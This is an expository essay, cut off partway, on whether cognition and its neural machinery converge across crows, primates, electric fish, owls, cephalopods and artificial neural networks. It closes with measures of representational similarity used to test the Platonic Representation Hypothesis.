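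In both species, the pattern of errors is evidence against a single store for the whole scene, which would fill up regardless of which side the squares were on. The crows had to keep their heads straight while the squares were on the screen, so that each eye saw only the squares on its own side. They found the changed square 96 per cent of the time when it was alone on its side, 78 per cent when there were two squares on that side, and 58 per cent when there were three. Extra squares on the other side made little difference to the crows and almost none to the monkeys. The errors don't show whether the limit lies in memory or in the senses that feed it.

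Above the limit, the crows' performance dropped sharply at five squares, while the monkeys' levelled off. Levelling off fits a memory with a fixed number of slots, since a fifth square should not disturb the four already stored. A sharper drop fits a memory that spreads a limited resource over everything it holds, so that each addition makes the rest less precise. But recordings from monkeys' brains also fit the shared-resource account for squares on the same side, so a difference in the kind of memory can't be the whole explanation. The crows may simply have lost motivation. Balakhonov and Rose conclude that behaviour alone cannot show whether the same mechanism limits both species.

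Even a perfect match would not prove convergence. Cartmill (2017) points out in *Convergent?* that we can call a shared trait convergent only if we know how widely it occurs and what the ancestral state was. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals could already hold four items, crows and monkeys may have kept an old ability that pigeons lost. Pigeons' low scores make a separate origin in crows more plausible, but two or three species are too few to settle the question.

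### One algorithm in two electric fish

Biologists can identify an algorithm step by step when the behaviour is simpler and the experiments are more direct. *Eigenmannia*, a fish from South America, and *Gymnarchus*, a fish from Africa, both generate a weak electric field around themselves. Nearby objects distort the field, and receptors all over the skin detect the distortion, which helps the fish find prey. Each fish's field oscillates at its own steady frequency, between about 250 and 600 cycles a second.

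Two weakly electric fish with nearly equal frequencies jam each other's electric sense, so both shift their frequencies. Biologists call this the jamming avoidance response. In an example from *Evolution of Time-Coding Systems in Weakly Electric Fishes* (Kawasaki, 2009), a fish at 400 cycles a second meets one at 398. The first goes up to about 405 and the other drops to about 393.

The two lineages evolved their electric sense separately. Many early fishes could detect weak electric fields, but an ancestor of most modern fishes lost the ability. It later evolved again in two groups, and some fish in each group also evolved an electric organ and a new type of receptor tuned to the organ's output.

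The hard part of the jamming avoidance response is choosing whether to raise or lower the signal's frequency. A fish's signal at 400 cycles a second combines with a neighbour's at 398 into one that swells and fades twice a second, and a neighbour at 402 would produce the same rhythm. *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response* (Kawasaki, 1996) describes four features that the two species' solutions share.

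Neither fish compares its neighbour's frequency with that of its own pacemaker, the group of brain cells that sets the frequency of its signal, though this would be the obvious method. Experimenters silenced the electric organ with curare, a paralysing drug, and replaced the fish's signal with an artificial one at a chosen frequency. They added a second signal to imitate a neighbour. Both species responded to the difference between the two artificial signals, whatever the pacemaker's frequency.

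Instead, the fish analyse the mixture of signals at their skin. Let *D* be the neighbour's frequency minus the fish's own, and let *a* be the strength of the neighbour's signal relative to the fish's own. If *a* is small, the mixture at time *t* has approximately

strength = 1 + *a* cos(2π*Dt*)

timing shift = *a* sin(2π*Dt*)

where a positive shift means that the cycles arrive early. Changing the sign of *D* leaves the strength as it was but reverses the timing shift. A fish can therefore find the sign by combining the two. When the neighbour's frequency is lower, the cycles arrive early while the signal is growing and late while it is fading. When the neighbour's frequency is higher, they arrive late while it is growing and early while it is fading.

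The third shared feature is that both species judge whether a signal is early by comparing its timing at different patches of skin, since they can't use their pacemakers as a clock. A fish's own field reaches its whole body about equally, while a neighbour's field affects some patches more than others and shifts the timing further there. When experimenters removed these differences between patches, both species stopped responding.

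These comparisons can mislead, depending on the direction of the neighbour's field. Suppose that the neighbour's relative strength is 0.3 at one patch and 0.1 at another. Measured against the weaker patch, the stronger one shows a timing shift in the correct direction. Measured against the stronger patch, the weaker one seems to shift the wrong way. Both species solve this, in the fourth feature, by adding up results from all over the body and giving more weight to patches where the strength varies more. In a simplified version with two patches, the contributions are

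0.3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.06

0.1 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.02

and the total, 0.04, has the correct sign. For any two strengths *a* and *b*, the total is (*a* − *b*)², which is never negative and is zero only if the patches are affected equally. That agrees with the failure of the response when experimenters made the patches alike.

*Gymnarchus* uses its hindbrain to compare the timing at different patches of skin, while *Eigenmannia* uses its midbrain. But the local wiring is very similar. In both fish, timing signals reach the comparing cells by two routes, one of which runs through giant cells with widely branching fibres. The two species are also about equally sensitive, responding to timing shifts of only 100 to 300 billionths of a second.

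The likeness is more impressive because a closer relative of *Gymnarchus* uses a different method. *Gnathonemus*, another African electric fish, separates its own pulses from its neighbours' by sending an internal copy of each pulse command to its sensory areas. *Gymnarchus* has no such connection, so in this respect it is more like its distant relative on another continent than like *Gnathonemus*.

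"The same algorithm" here means that the algorithms match on the four features. By 1996, Kawasaki could compare the nerve cells for only one step, the comparison of timing, and nobody knew how either brain added up the results from the whole body. Shared ancestry may also have helped produce the match, since both lineages started with the same basic set of brain regions. *Convergent mosaic brain evolution* reports that the proportions of those regions have shifted in similar ways in the two electric lineages.

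Knowing the algorithm is also not enough to predict how the fish will behave in the wild. Restrained fish in the laboratory move their frequencies apart, but *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes free-swimming *Eigenmannia* that sometimes kept their frequencies close together for long periods.

### Two ways to locate a sound

Sound localization appears to be the opposite case, in which separate lineages solve the same problem with different algorithms. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. The difference is at most about a quarter of a millisecond for a barn owl and about half that for a gerbil, yet both animals use it to judge direction. Eardrums evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and mammals, and researchers generally think the circuits for comparing input from the two ears did too.

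In 1948, the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to find a sound's direction with delay lines. Signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres towards a row of cells, and each cell responds most strongly when both signals arrive at once. The fibres differ in length, so each cell has its own delay. If a sound reaches the left ear 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) early, the most active cell will be the one whose left-hand route takes 50 microseconds longer than its right-hand route. The position of the most active cell in the row represents the direction of the sound.

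Around 1990, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found nearly this arrangement in the barn owl. Fibres from the two ears enter a structure in the brainstem from opposite sides and act as delay lines. The cells between them form a map of time differences. For years, many researchers assumed that mammals used the same method.

In 2001, David McAlpine and colleagues reported that many cells in guinea pigs preferred time differences between the ears larger than the animal's head could produce. This makes more sense if the brain uses the slopes of the cells' response curves than if it looks for the most active cell, because no natural sound would bring those cells to their peak. A broadly tuned cell's firing changes little when a sound moves near the cell's preferred position, but changes a lot when the sound moves along the slope to either side. The slopes of these cells lie across the space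 in front of the animal, where small movements matter most.

On this account, each side of the brain has one broad channel, and the brain judges a sound's direction from the balance between the two. A sound straight ahead excites both equally, and one from the left excites the right-hand channel more. In 2002, Antje Brand and colleagues added evidence from gerbils. When they blocked inhibitory signals to the cells that compare the two ears, the cells' preferred time difference moved towards zero. This suggested that precisely timed inhibition, rather than the length of the fibres, sets the delay.

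Later work has complicated the contrast between owls and mammals. Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best code depends on the size of the head and the frequency of the sound. A barn owl locates sounds of several thousand cycles a second. At 5,000 cycles a second, one cycle lasts 0.2 milliseconds, so the time differences the owl's head produces span more than one cycle, and a spread of differently tuned cells works best. At 500 cycles a second, the gerbil's range of time differences covers only about an eighth of a cycle, and two broad channels work better. For people, they calculated that two channels work best at low frequencies and a spread of cells at higher ones. The difference between owl and gerbil may therefore reflect the physics of their heads and hearing more than their ancestry.

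Researchers have also questioned whether mammals reduce everything to two channels. In 2013, Dan Goodman and colleagues found in simulations that comparing the totals from the two sides worked poorly for realistic sounds, while a method that used the differences between individual cells worked much better. In the same year, Mitchell Day and Bertrand Delgutte reached a similar conclusion from recordings in rabbits. In 2015, Tom Franken and colleagues argued from recordings inside the relevant cells of living gerbils that the delays come largely from the cells' own electrical properties, not from timed inhibition.

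The owl may locate a sound by averaging over all the active cells in its map, rather than just finding the most active one. Owls tend to underestimate how far to the side a sound is. In 2011, Brian Fischer and José Luis Peña showed that averaging would produce this error, because the map has more cells for the space in front. The error is a signature in the same sense as the crows' errors, and it favours the averaging explanation.

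Owls and gerbils share an algorithm in broad terms, since both have cells that respond when signals from the two ears arrive together. They differ in the details of how they delay those signals and probably in how they use the cells' activity, though less than the textbook contrast suggests.

### Do the categories come from us?

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that comparisons like the one between ravens and apes can show what they are meant to. Psychologists look in other species for categories taken from the study of humans, such as planning, executive control and theory of mind. Barton and Barrett object that psychologists tend to treat an animal's senses and limbs as nuisances to control for, as if cognition were a separate stage between input and output that could be the same in any body. They think no such stage exists.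 For example, visual areas throughout the primate brain also contribute to working memory and number, and Barton and Barrett see no principled way to separate seeing from thinking.

Some of Barton and Barrett's evidence comes from babies. Infants who make the A-not-B error can pass the test if an experimenter attaches weights to their arms at the right moment, or stands them up instead of sitting them down. If the test measured only whether a baby has a stable mental representation of the hidden object, weights or posture should make no difference. They also cite an experiment in which three species of monkey watched sleight-of-hand tricks. Whether the monkeys correctly anticipated the outcome depended partly on whether their own thumbs were opposable.

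Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, raise the related worry that our judgments of similarity may reflect how humans sort the world more than anything in the animals. They ask whether any of the species we group together as clever would see one another as clever. Even the same object may not present the same problem to two species, since a chimpanzee can crack nuts with a stone that a raven can't lift.

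The raven study's "theory of mind" tasks included following a person's gaze upwards, which Pika and colleagues say is at most a precursor of understanding other minds. An ape and a raven could look up for different reasons and still get the same score. If many psychological categories are like this, the four levels cannot be cleanly separated. We could not first establish that two species share a capability and then ask about its algorithm, because in naming the capability we would already have assumed a human way of doing things.

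Barton and Barrett accept that distantly related species face common problems, such as putting actions in the right order to obtain a reward, and that their behaviour can converge. But they object to inferring a shared process from similar behaviour. They propose reconnecting comparative psychology with neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour.

Investigators can compare species without starting from a human category. They can define a task by the physical relation between what reaches an animal's senses and what it does, propose a procedure, and predict what will happen when they interfere with one step. Kawasaki's account of the two electric fish does this. Humans have no electric sense and no everyday word for comparing the timing of signals across the skin, so the likeness between the fish is hardly a projection of our own minds. The two fish carry out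 a step of the same procedure in different parts of the brain, which shows that the same algorithm can be implemented in different ways.

The same case also partly supports Barton and Barrett. The procedure works because a fish's own field reaches its skin evenly and a neighbour's does not, so it would be useless to an animal without an electric organ. The two species that converged on it had similar bodies and faced the same practical problem, so they are not evidence that an algorithm can recur in very different bodies. Head size and hearing range also seem to influence which code works best for locating sounds. Yet we can compare the owl with the gerbil only because "find the direction from the difference in arrival time" describes the same task for both. We can therefore describe the levels separately, even though the body helps determine which algorithms are likely to evolve.

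This helps less with planning or theory of mind, because nobody has yet defined those tasks as precisely. The crows' memory test is an intermediate case. Its task is well defined, but the crows could glance around the squares before choosing, while the monkeys had to answer with a single eye movement. It would be useful to test monkeys with the same freedom. If their scores then fell as steeply as the crows' did at five squares, the difference was probably due to how the animals could look and respond. If their scores still levelled off, a difference in memory would become more likely.

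## How much of the physical machinery recurs?

Ravens and crows score close to apes on many cognitive tests, although a crow's brain weighs 8 to 10 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. The crow's brain also lacks the layered sheet of cortex that covers most of a mammal's forebrain, and many neuroscientists believed that complex thought required one. The similar scores could be because quite different machinery can support similar abilities, or because the two kinds of brain are more alike than they look, and there is evidence for both.

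### Two forebrains from one ancestor

The comparison mainly concerns the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. Judging from living reptiles, the last common ancestor of birds and mammals had a small and simple pallium. It then enlarged separately in the two lineages (Mallatt and Feinberg, 2021, *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*).

In mammals, the top part of the embryonic pallium develops into the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of cells. In birds, it develops into the hyperpallium, a bulge on top of the brain. Most of the rest of a bird's pallium lies in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a thick mass beneath a fluid-filled cavity in the brain, and mammals have nothing that looks like it. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a comparison of a turtle with a gecko,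 suggests that the common ancestor already had such a ridge. But both animals are reptiles, so they are better evidence about the ancestor of reptiles and birds than about the older ancestor that reptiles and birds share with mammals.

The layout also differs, with the area most involved in flexible choice at the front of a mammal's pallium but at the back of a bird's. At the largest scale, though, the connections look similar. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* describes five densely interconnected hubs in the pigeon, and the most central regions matter for cognition in both mammals and birds. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, caution that many species have such efficient networks, whether or not they are clever, so the resemblance may not explain any shared ability.

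### Cortex-like wiring in pigeons and owls

In 2020, Martin Stacho, Güntürkün and colleagues reported a closer resemblance in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*. They shone polarised light through thin slices of brain. The fatty sheaths of nerve fibres alter the light depending on which way the fibres run, so the researchers could map the fibres' directions in three dimensions. They also used tracers, substances that neurons carry along their fibres, to see which cells connect to which.

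In pigeons and barn owls, researchers found layers and columns in all the sensory areas, within a grid of fibres that crossed at right angles. A similar small circuit repeated from column to column, whichever sense the area served, and long fibres linked the columns to one another and to distant regions. The circuits were nearly identical in the two birds, which are only distantly related. The sensory areas make up more than half of the pallium.

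Güntürkün and colleagues describe two differences between bird and mammal brains. In birds, the layer that receives sensory signals gets much more feedback from other layers. The dorsal ventricular ridge also has no output layer of its own and sends its commands through a separate cluster of cells. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used viruses to trace one of the pigeon's visual circuits. It found connections in both directions, but those leading away from the input area dominated. This is compatible with unusually heavy feedback, though feedback is not the dominant direction, at least in this circuit.

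The areas that matter most for planning and working memory have no such grid. They consist of clusters of cells without layers, and nobody knows much about their internal wiring. The study therefore shows that cortex-like wiring recurs for sensory processing, and that complex cognition does not require it.

Güntürkün and colleagues argue that the columns in the ridge must have evolved separately from ours, because the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo. Others, following the anatomist Harvey Karten, trace ancestry through cell types and circuits rather than position. On their view, birds and mammals could have inherited the same circuit, even though it ended up in different places.

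### Cells, development and gene regulation

Three papers published in *Science* in 2025 bear on this disagreement. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice. They worked out when the neurons of known sensory circuits formed in the embryo, measured which genes individual cells were using, and modelled development mathematically. Matching cells formed at different times and in different regions, which one would not expect if the circuits had been inherited whole. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the paper's authors, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop very differently.

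*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared catalogues of cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, matched across the groups, as did excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere had diverged. In chickens, neurons in the hyperpallium and in part of the ridge start out in different places, but their gene activity becomes more similar late in development. This weakens any argument based on embryonic position alone, including the argument that the columns originated separately.

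*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025) compares cell types across species by their enhancers, the stretches of DNA where proteins bind to switch genes on. Each type of cell relies on its own combination of binding sites, and the team trained deep-learning models to recognise these combinations. Inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells matched closely across species, while excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees. Neurons of the mesopallium, a region of the bird's pallium, best matched those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Zaremba and colleagues also saw this similarity in gene activity.

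The agreement between two methods on the mesopallium makes some shared inheritance there more plausible. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* likewise treats the cell types of vertebrate forebrains as largely conserved despite their different layouts. But similar gene activity doesn't establish similar wiring, and findings from chickens may not hold for crows. These studies are mainly evidence about where the bird pallium came from, and they don't explain why some birds are cleverer than others.

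| Likeness between birds and mammals | Probable origin |
|---|---|
| Most types of inhibitory neuron | Inherited |
| Excitatory neurons of the hippocampus | Inherited |
| Basic chain of input, relay and output cells | Inherited |
| Gene activity in mesopallium and deep cortical layers | Perhaps inherited |
| Columns and crossing fibres in sensory areas | Probably separate |
| Area that works like the prefrontal cortex | Probably separate, but built from inherited parts |

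### Four features that may be hard to replace

Güntürkün and colleagues propose that complex cognition in birds and mammals depends on four features, which the two groups evolved separately because few alternatives would work:

- many associative neurons in the pallium, meaning neurons that lie between the sensory and motor systems
- an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of fibres that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from success, to the associative areas
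- changeable patterns of activity that hold information in working memory.

The case for the first feature starts with neuron density, since bird brains hold about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same volume. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many neurons in its pallium. Even so, a raven has only about 1.2 billion pallial neurons, compared with a chimpanzee's 7.4 billion. Güntürkün and colleagues therefore emphasize associative neurons. A crow has about as many of these as there are neurons in a chimpanzee's prefrontal cortex. The researchers concede that this comparison favors the crow, because chimpanzees have associative neurons elsewhere too.

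The bird's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex is the nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL, at the back of the ridge. Like the prefrontal cortex, it has the densest dopamine supply in the pallium and contains neurons that respond to abstract rules and numbers. Some of these neurons stay more active while the animal remembers something. In monkeys, this kind of activity comes in short bursts on any single trial and looks steady only when averaged over many trials. Güntürkün's group found similar bursts in crows.

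These similarities are real, but the four features come from comparing two successful lineages, and many other shared features could have been listed. Pigeons also have an NCL with a rich dopamine supply but learn abstract rules much more slowly than crows, so this feature can't by itself account for the crow's abilities. Crocodiles have a small NCL too, so the structure may be old among birds and their relatives. The dopamine system is older still, since other vertebrates also have one.

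A bird or mammal that reasoned as well as a crow without one of the features would show that the feature isn't necessary. Evidence that the common ancestor already had something like an NCL wouldn't make the feature less important, but the feature would no longer be evidence of convergence. The most useful test would compare close relatives with different abilities to see whether the features vary with the abilities. There is some support for neuron numbers, since the number of pallial neurons best predicted complex cognition across 111 bird species. Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative and ask for such tests.

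They also describe a possible difference in how birds and mammals store memories. Mammals seem to consolidate memories during sleep through exchanges between the hippocampus and cortex, accompanied by brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. They write that birds lack both the ripples and the direct link from the hippocampus to the prefrontal area. But in 2021 Hannah Payne, Galen Lynch and Dmitriy Aronov reported ripples in the hippocampus of the tufted titmouse, a bird that hides food, so the difference may be smaller than it seemed.

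### The vertical lobe of octopus and cuttlefish

Birds and mammals inherited many of the same parts, so octopuses and cuttlefish are a harder test of whether the machinery recurs. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps making complex exploratory movements. Barton and Barrett add that the motor regions of its central brain lack a body map like the one in mammals. They doubt that octopus intelligence is more than superficially similar to ours.

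The octopus's vertical lobe, at the top of its central brain, nevertheless has a familiar layout. Brian Boycott and J. Z. Young showed in the 1950s that octopuses without it have trouble learning and remembering. About 1.8 million incoming fibres send signals to some 25 million small cells, which in turn send signals to roughly 65,000 large output cells. Neuroscientists call this plan "fan-out, fan-in". The mammalian cerebellum and the mushroom bodies of insects, which store memories of smells, have the same plan.

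The standard explanation for this plan is that each small cell responds to a different combination of inputs, so two similar smells excite rather different sets of cells and the animal can learn to approach one and avoid the other. In a fruit fly, each small cell typically combines about six or seven inputs. In 2023, Flavie Bidel, Yaron Meirovitch and colleagues traced the octopus's connections in electron-microscope images and found that most of its small cells take input from a single fibre, so they can't detect combinations. A much rarer type of small cell does combine inputs, but it probably inhibits the others. The octopus therefore shares the fly's wiring plan but may not use the same algorithm.

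Octopus and cuttlefish also differ from each other. Learning depends on lasting changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Tal Shomrat, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues reported in 2011 that these changes occur at the fan-out stage in the octopus and at the fan-in stage in the cuttlefish, although both animals inherited the lobe from a common ancestor. The cuttlefish is more like a fly in this respect, since flies also learn at the fan-in stage. The chemical messenger is glutamate at the fan-out stage and acetylcholine at the fan-in stage. The octopus's synapses also strengthen without the NMDA receptor, a molecule required for the best-known form of strengthening in the mammalian hippocampus.

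The difference in site could affect what the animals learn. Strengthening a synapse at the fan-out changes the signal to every output cell further along that route, while the effect of a change at the fan-in can be confined to one output cell. New lessons might therefore interfere with old ones more in octopuses than in cuttlefish, though other parts of the network could compensate.

Güntürkün and colleagues ask whether their four features extend beyond vertebrates. An octopus has no pallium, so one would first have to redefine the features by what they do. It has many neurons between its senses and muscles, and chemical systems that could signal success. No one knows whether any part of its brain works like a prefrontal area.

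### Can one kind of mind have many physical bases?

In 1967, many philosophers held that each kind of mental state was identical to one kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam argued that year that a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, and that the theory would fail if the physical state underlying hunger differed between them. In 1974, Jerry Fodor made a more general argument. Economists can state laws about money even though coins, notes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common. Fodor argued that psychologists might likewise find laws about minds that correspond to nothing uniform in the brain.

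William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that such examples depend on a change of grain. We call two animals hungry by ignoring many differences in how they feel and behave, and then describe their brains in enough detail to make them look different. With a coarse description of both, mind and brain may each count as the same. With a fine description, each may count as different. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro developed this kind of objection in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Mallatt and Feinberg set out their conditions for a genuine case, which come to roughly this:

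- The two systems belong to the same mental kind.
- Their physical bases differ.
- The differences lie in how the systems do whatever makes them members of that kind.
- The differences are greater than the ordinary variation within the kind.

A red corkscrew and a blue one fail the third condition, because colour doesn't help to remove a cork. A corkscrew and a pump that forces air under the cork would meet it. But there are only a few practical ways to remove a cork, and in an earlier book Shapiro argued that natural selection can likewise reach only a handful of working designs for minds.

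A famous experiment on ferrets fails the first condition. Researchers redirected the visual pathway of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The animals still responded to light as something seen, but they saw less sharply than normal ferrets. Mallatt and Feinberg agree with Polger and Shapiro that this was not quite the same ability as normal sight, and so not a case of one ability with two physical bases.

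Polger and Shapiro follow Karten in holding that birds and mammals share the same basic circuit, a chain of input, relay and output cells. Mallatt and Feinberg reply that this chain can't be what produces the higher abilities, because lampreys have it too but lack those abilities. They point instead to the extra feedback in birds and to a direct route from the ridge's input cells to a region that prepares movement, and conclude that the bird case meets all four conditions.

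Mallatt and Feinberg's reply about the lamprey is convincing, but their conclusion goes further than the evidence. Crows and monkeys performed differently when they had more squares to remember than they could hold, so they may not have quite the same kind of memory. Nobody has shown that the additional feedback contributes to how a bird remembers or plans, and Mallatt and Feinberg say only that the differences are probably relevant. They also set aside the columns because birds and mammals evolved them separately. But if the columns evolved separately and do the same job, they are evidence of convergence in implementation and therefore count against multiple realization.

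Squid and fish provide a simpler case, in which the physics is known. Both escape from danger by means of very fast nerve fibres. The speed of a signal along a fibre is roughly proportional to

(1/*C*) × √(*d* / 4*RS*)

where *d* is the fibre's diameter, *C* and *R* are the capacitance and resistance of its membrane, and *S* is the resistance of the fluid inside. Squid have very wide fibres, of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The corresponding fibres in fish measure less than a tenth of a millimetre but have a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator. If *n* layers of insulation divide *C* by *n* and multiply *R* by *n*, the speed rises by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred layers make the signal ten times faster. To gain as much by width alone, the fibre would have to be a hundred times wider.

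Mallatt and Feinberg count this as multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro would probably disagree. They discuss a similar example, electrical resistance, and say that different values of the same variables are not different ways of doing something. Mallatt and Feinberg have the stronger case here, because growing a sheath takes extra cells, not just more or less of the same material. But a fast signal is not a mental state, and the same formula covers both solutions.

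The vertical lobe comes closer to what Putnam needed. The third condition looks secure, because where a network changes as it learns clearly matters to how it learns. The first condition looks insecure, because nobody has compared the errors of octopuses and cuttlefish closely enough to show that they learn in the same way. If one species did suffer more interference, Polger and Shapiro could say that it has a different kind of memory. On present evidence, a few different physical arrangements can support the same broadly described ability. No evidence from animals supports the claim that almost any arrangement would do, and it is still unknown whether minds that match in fine detail can differ physically.

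### What changes in a computer

All these brains face some of the same physical limits. Fibres take up space and use energy, which favours groups of cells with many connections inside the group and few outside it. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested this idea by evolving small simulated networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The networks seldom divided into such groups when the researchers selected only for performance, but usually did when they also penalised connections.

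Neurons are also slow and unreliable. They rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and many synapses often fail to pass a signal on. A person can recognise an object in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred steps in sequence, so a brain has to do a great deal in parallel and pool the signals of many cells. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as those of mammals.

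A processor goes through billions of steps a second and normally gets the same result each time. Moving data around a chip can use more energy than the arithmetic does, but the units of a neural network simulated on it have no physical distance between them, so a connection from one end of the network to the other need not use more energy than one between neighbours. Engineers can also copy a trained network exactly. They can apply one stored connection strength at every point of an image, whereas a brain has to grow and adjust separate synapses for each point.

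Brains have some features because wiring takes up space and energy or because cells are slow. We should therefore not expect computers to share those features. A chip's lack of columns or myelin is no evidence about whether the program running on it resembles a mind in other ways. The same trained network can run on chips with very different designs and give the same answers, apart from rounding. This is a clearer case of one procedure running on different physical machinery than any that biologists have found in animals.

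Artificial systems can also help show why a feature recurs in animals. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* suggests studying "synthetic minds", such as engineered neural networks and evolving robots, as an alternative to comparing species. It takes up the writer Kevin Kelly's idea that AI will produce "artificial aliens", which share some traits of human thinking but have others far outside anything that has evolved. If a feature of brains also developed in a network with no pressure to limit wiring, that pressure could not be the whole explanation for the feature, and the demands of the task would become a more likely one.

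This reasoning fails if the designers put the feature there. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modelled an early image-recognition network on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. Many later networks have kept its basic plan of small detectors repeated across the image, so this likeness to a cat's brain is copied.

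## Do neural networks trained separately form the same representations?

Fukushima's network resembled a cat's visual cortex because he designed it that way. With most modern neural networks, engineers choose the general layout and the training task, and training sets millions or billions of connection strengths. Nobody decides in advance what the internal states will represent. If two networks trained separately end up with similar internal states, they may have converged, although they may also have learned from much the same material.

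When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call the network's representation of that input. Researchers compare networks by looking at how similar each network's lists are for different inputs, for example whether both networks produce more similar lists for a cat and a dog than for a cat and a lorry. They can't compare lists from different networks number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the order of the numbers is arbitrary.

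### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different designs and learn different tasks from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and a network that learned enough from either images or text might recover the same structure behind both.

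Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on many visual tasks arranged a set of photographs in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

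Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect networks to converge on the same representations. First, each new task rules out some representations, so fewer work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness alone, but one that also has to name animals can't. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to get close to it. Third, a large network could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple fits, and they think this tendency grows with network size.

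These reasons make convergence plausible, but a shrinking set of workable representations may still contain many different ones. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified type of network in which separately trained copies can converge perfectly, even though most of the optimal solutions to their task do not match one another. Good performance therefore can't fully explain convergence in this case, so something about the training must favour the solutions that match.

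Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. After ideal training, the similarity between observations *a* and *b* in such a network is, up to a constant,

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are their separate probabilities. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the pictures and the sentences have the same probabilities. A network trained on either will then arrive at the same similarities. Real data don't meet this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, since many captions fit one picture and no picture expresses a belief in free speech. The prediction did roughly hold for colours. The colours that occur together in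 images and the colour words that occur together in text gave similar layouts, both close to the way people see colours.

### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares two networks *X* and *Y* on the same *n* items. Let *N*_X(*i*) be the *k* items that *X* places closest to item *i*, and *N*_Y(*i*) the *k* items that *Y* places closest to it. The score is

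*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_X(*i*) ∩ *N*_Y(*i*)| / *k*

where the vertical bars stand for the number of items on both lists. It is 1 if the networks agree on every item's neighbours and 0 if they never agree.

Suppose the items are photographs of a black cat, a white dog, a black car and a white lorry, with captions that don't mention colour. A vision model might arrange the photographs by both kind and colour. A language model might arrange the captions in a line, with the dog closer to the vehicles than the cat, because dogs often travel in cars. With *k* = 2, the neighbours could be as follows.

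| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, car | dog, car | 1 |
| Dog | cat, lorry | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Car | lorry, cat | lorry, dog | 0.5 |
| Lorry | car, dog | car, dog | 1 |

The average is 0.75, which is slightly above chance. Each item has only three possible neighbours, so two lists of two drawn at random would share two thirds of their entries on average. In general, the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1).

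Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions and *k* = 10, which gives a chance score of about 0.01. Their scores for vision and language models reached only 0.16, about sixteen times chance, which means that the models agreed on fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours on average. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

### Correcting for chance

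Chance inflates scores more with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' similarities for all pairs of items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this inflation is greater for large networks. Even two unrelated representations get a positive score, which rises as their lists of numbers get longer relative to the number of items. Large networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a large network has more chances to get a high score by luck.

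To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues paired the pictures with captions at random, searched again for the best layers, and repeated this many times. They then found the threshold *t* that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* becomes

(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

or zero if it is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.6 falls to 0.2 if *t* is 0.5.

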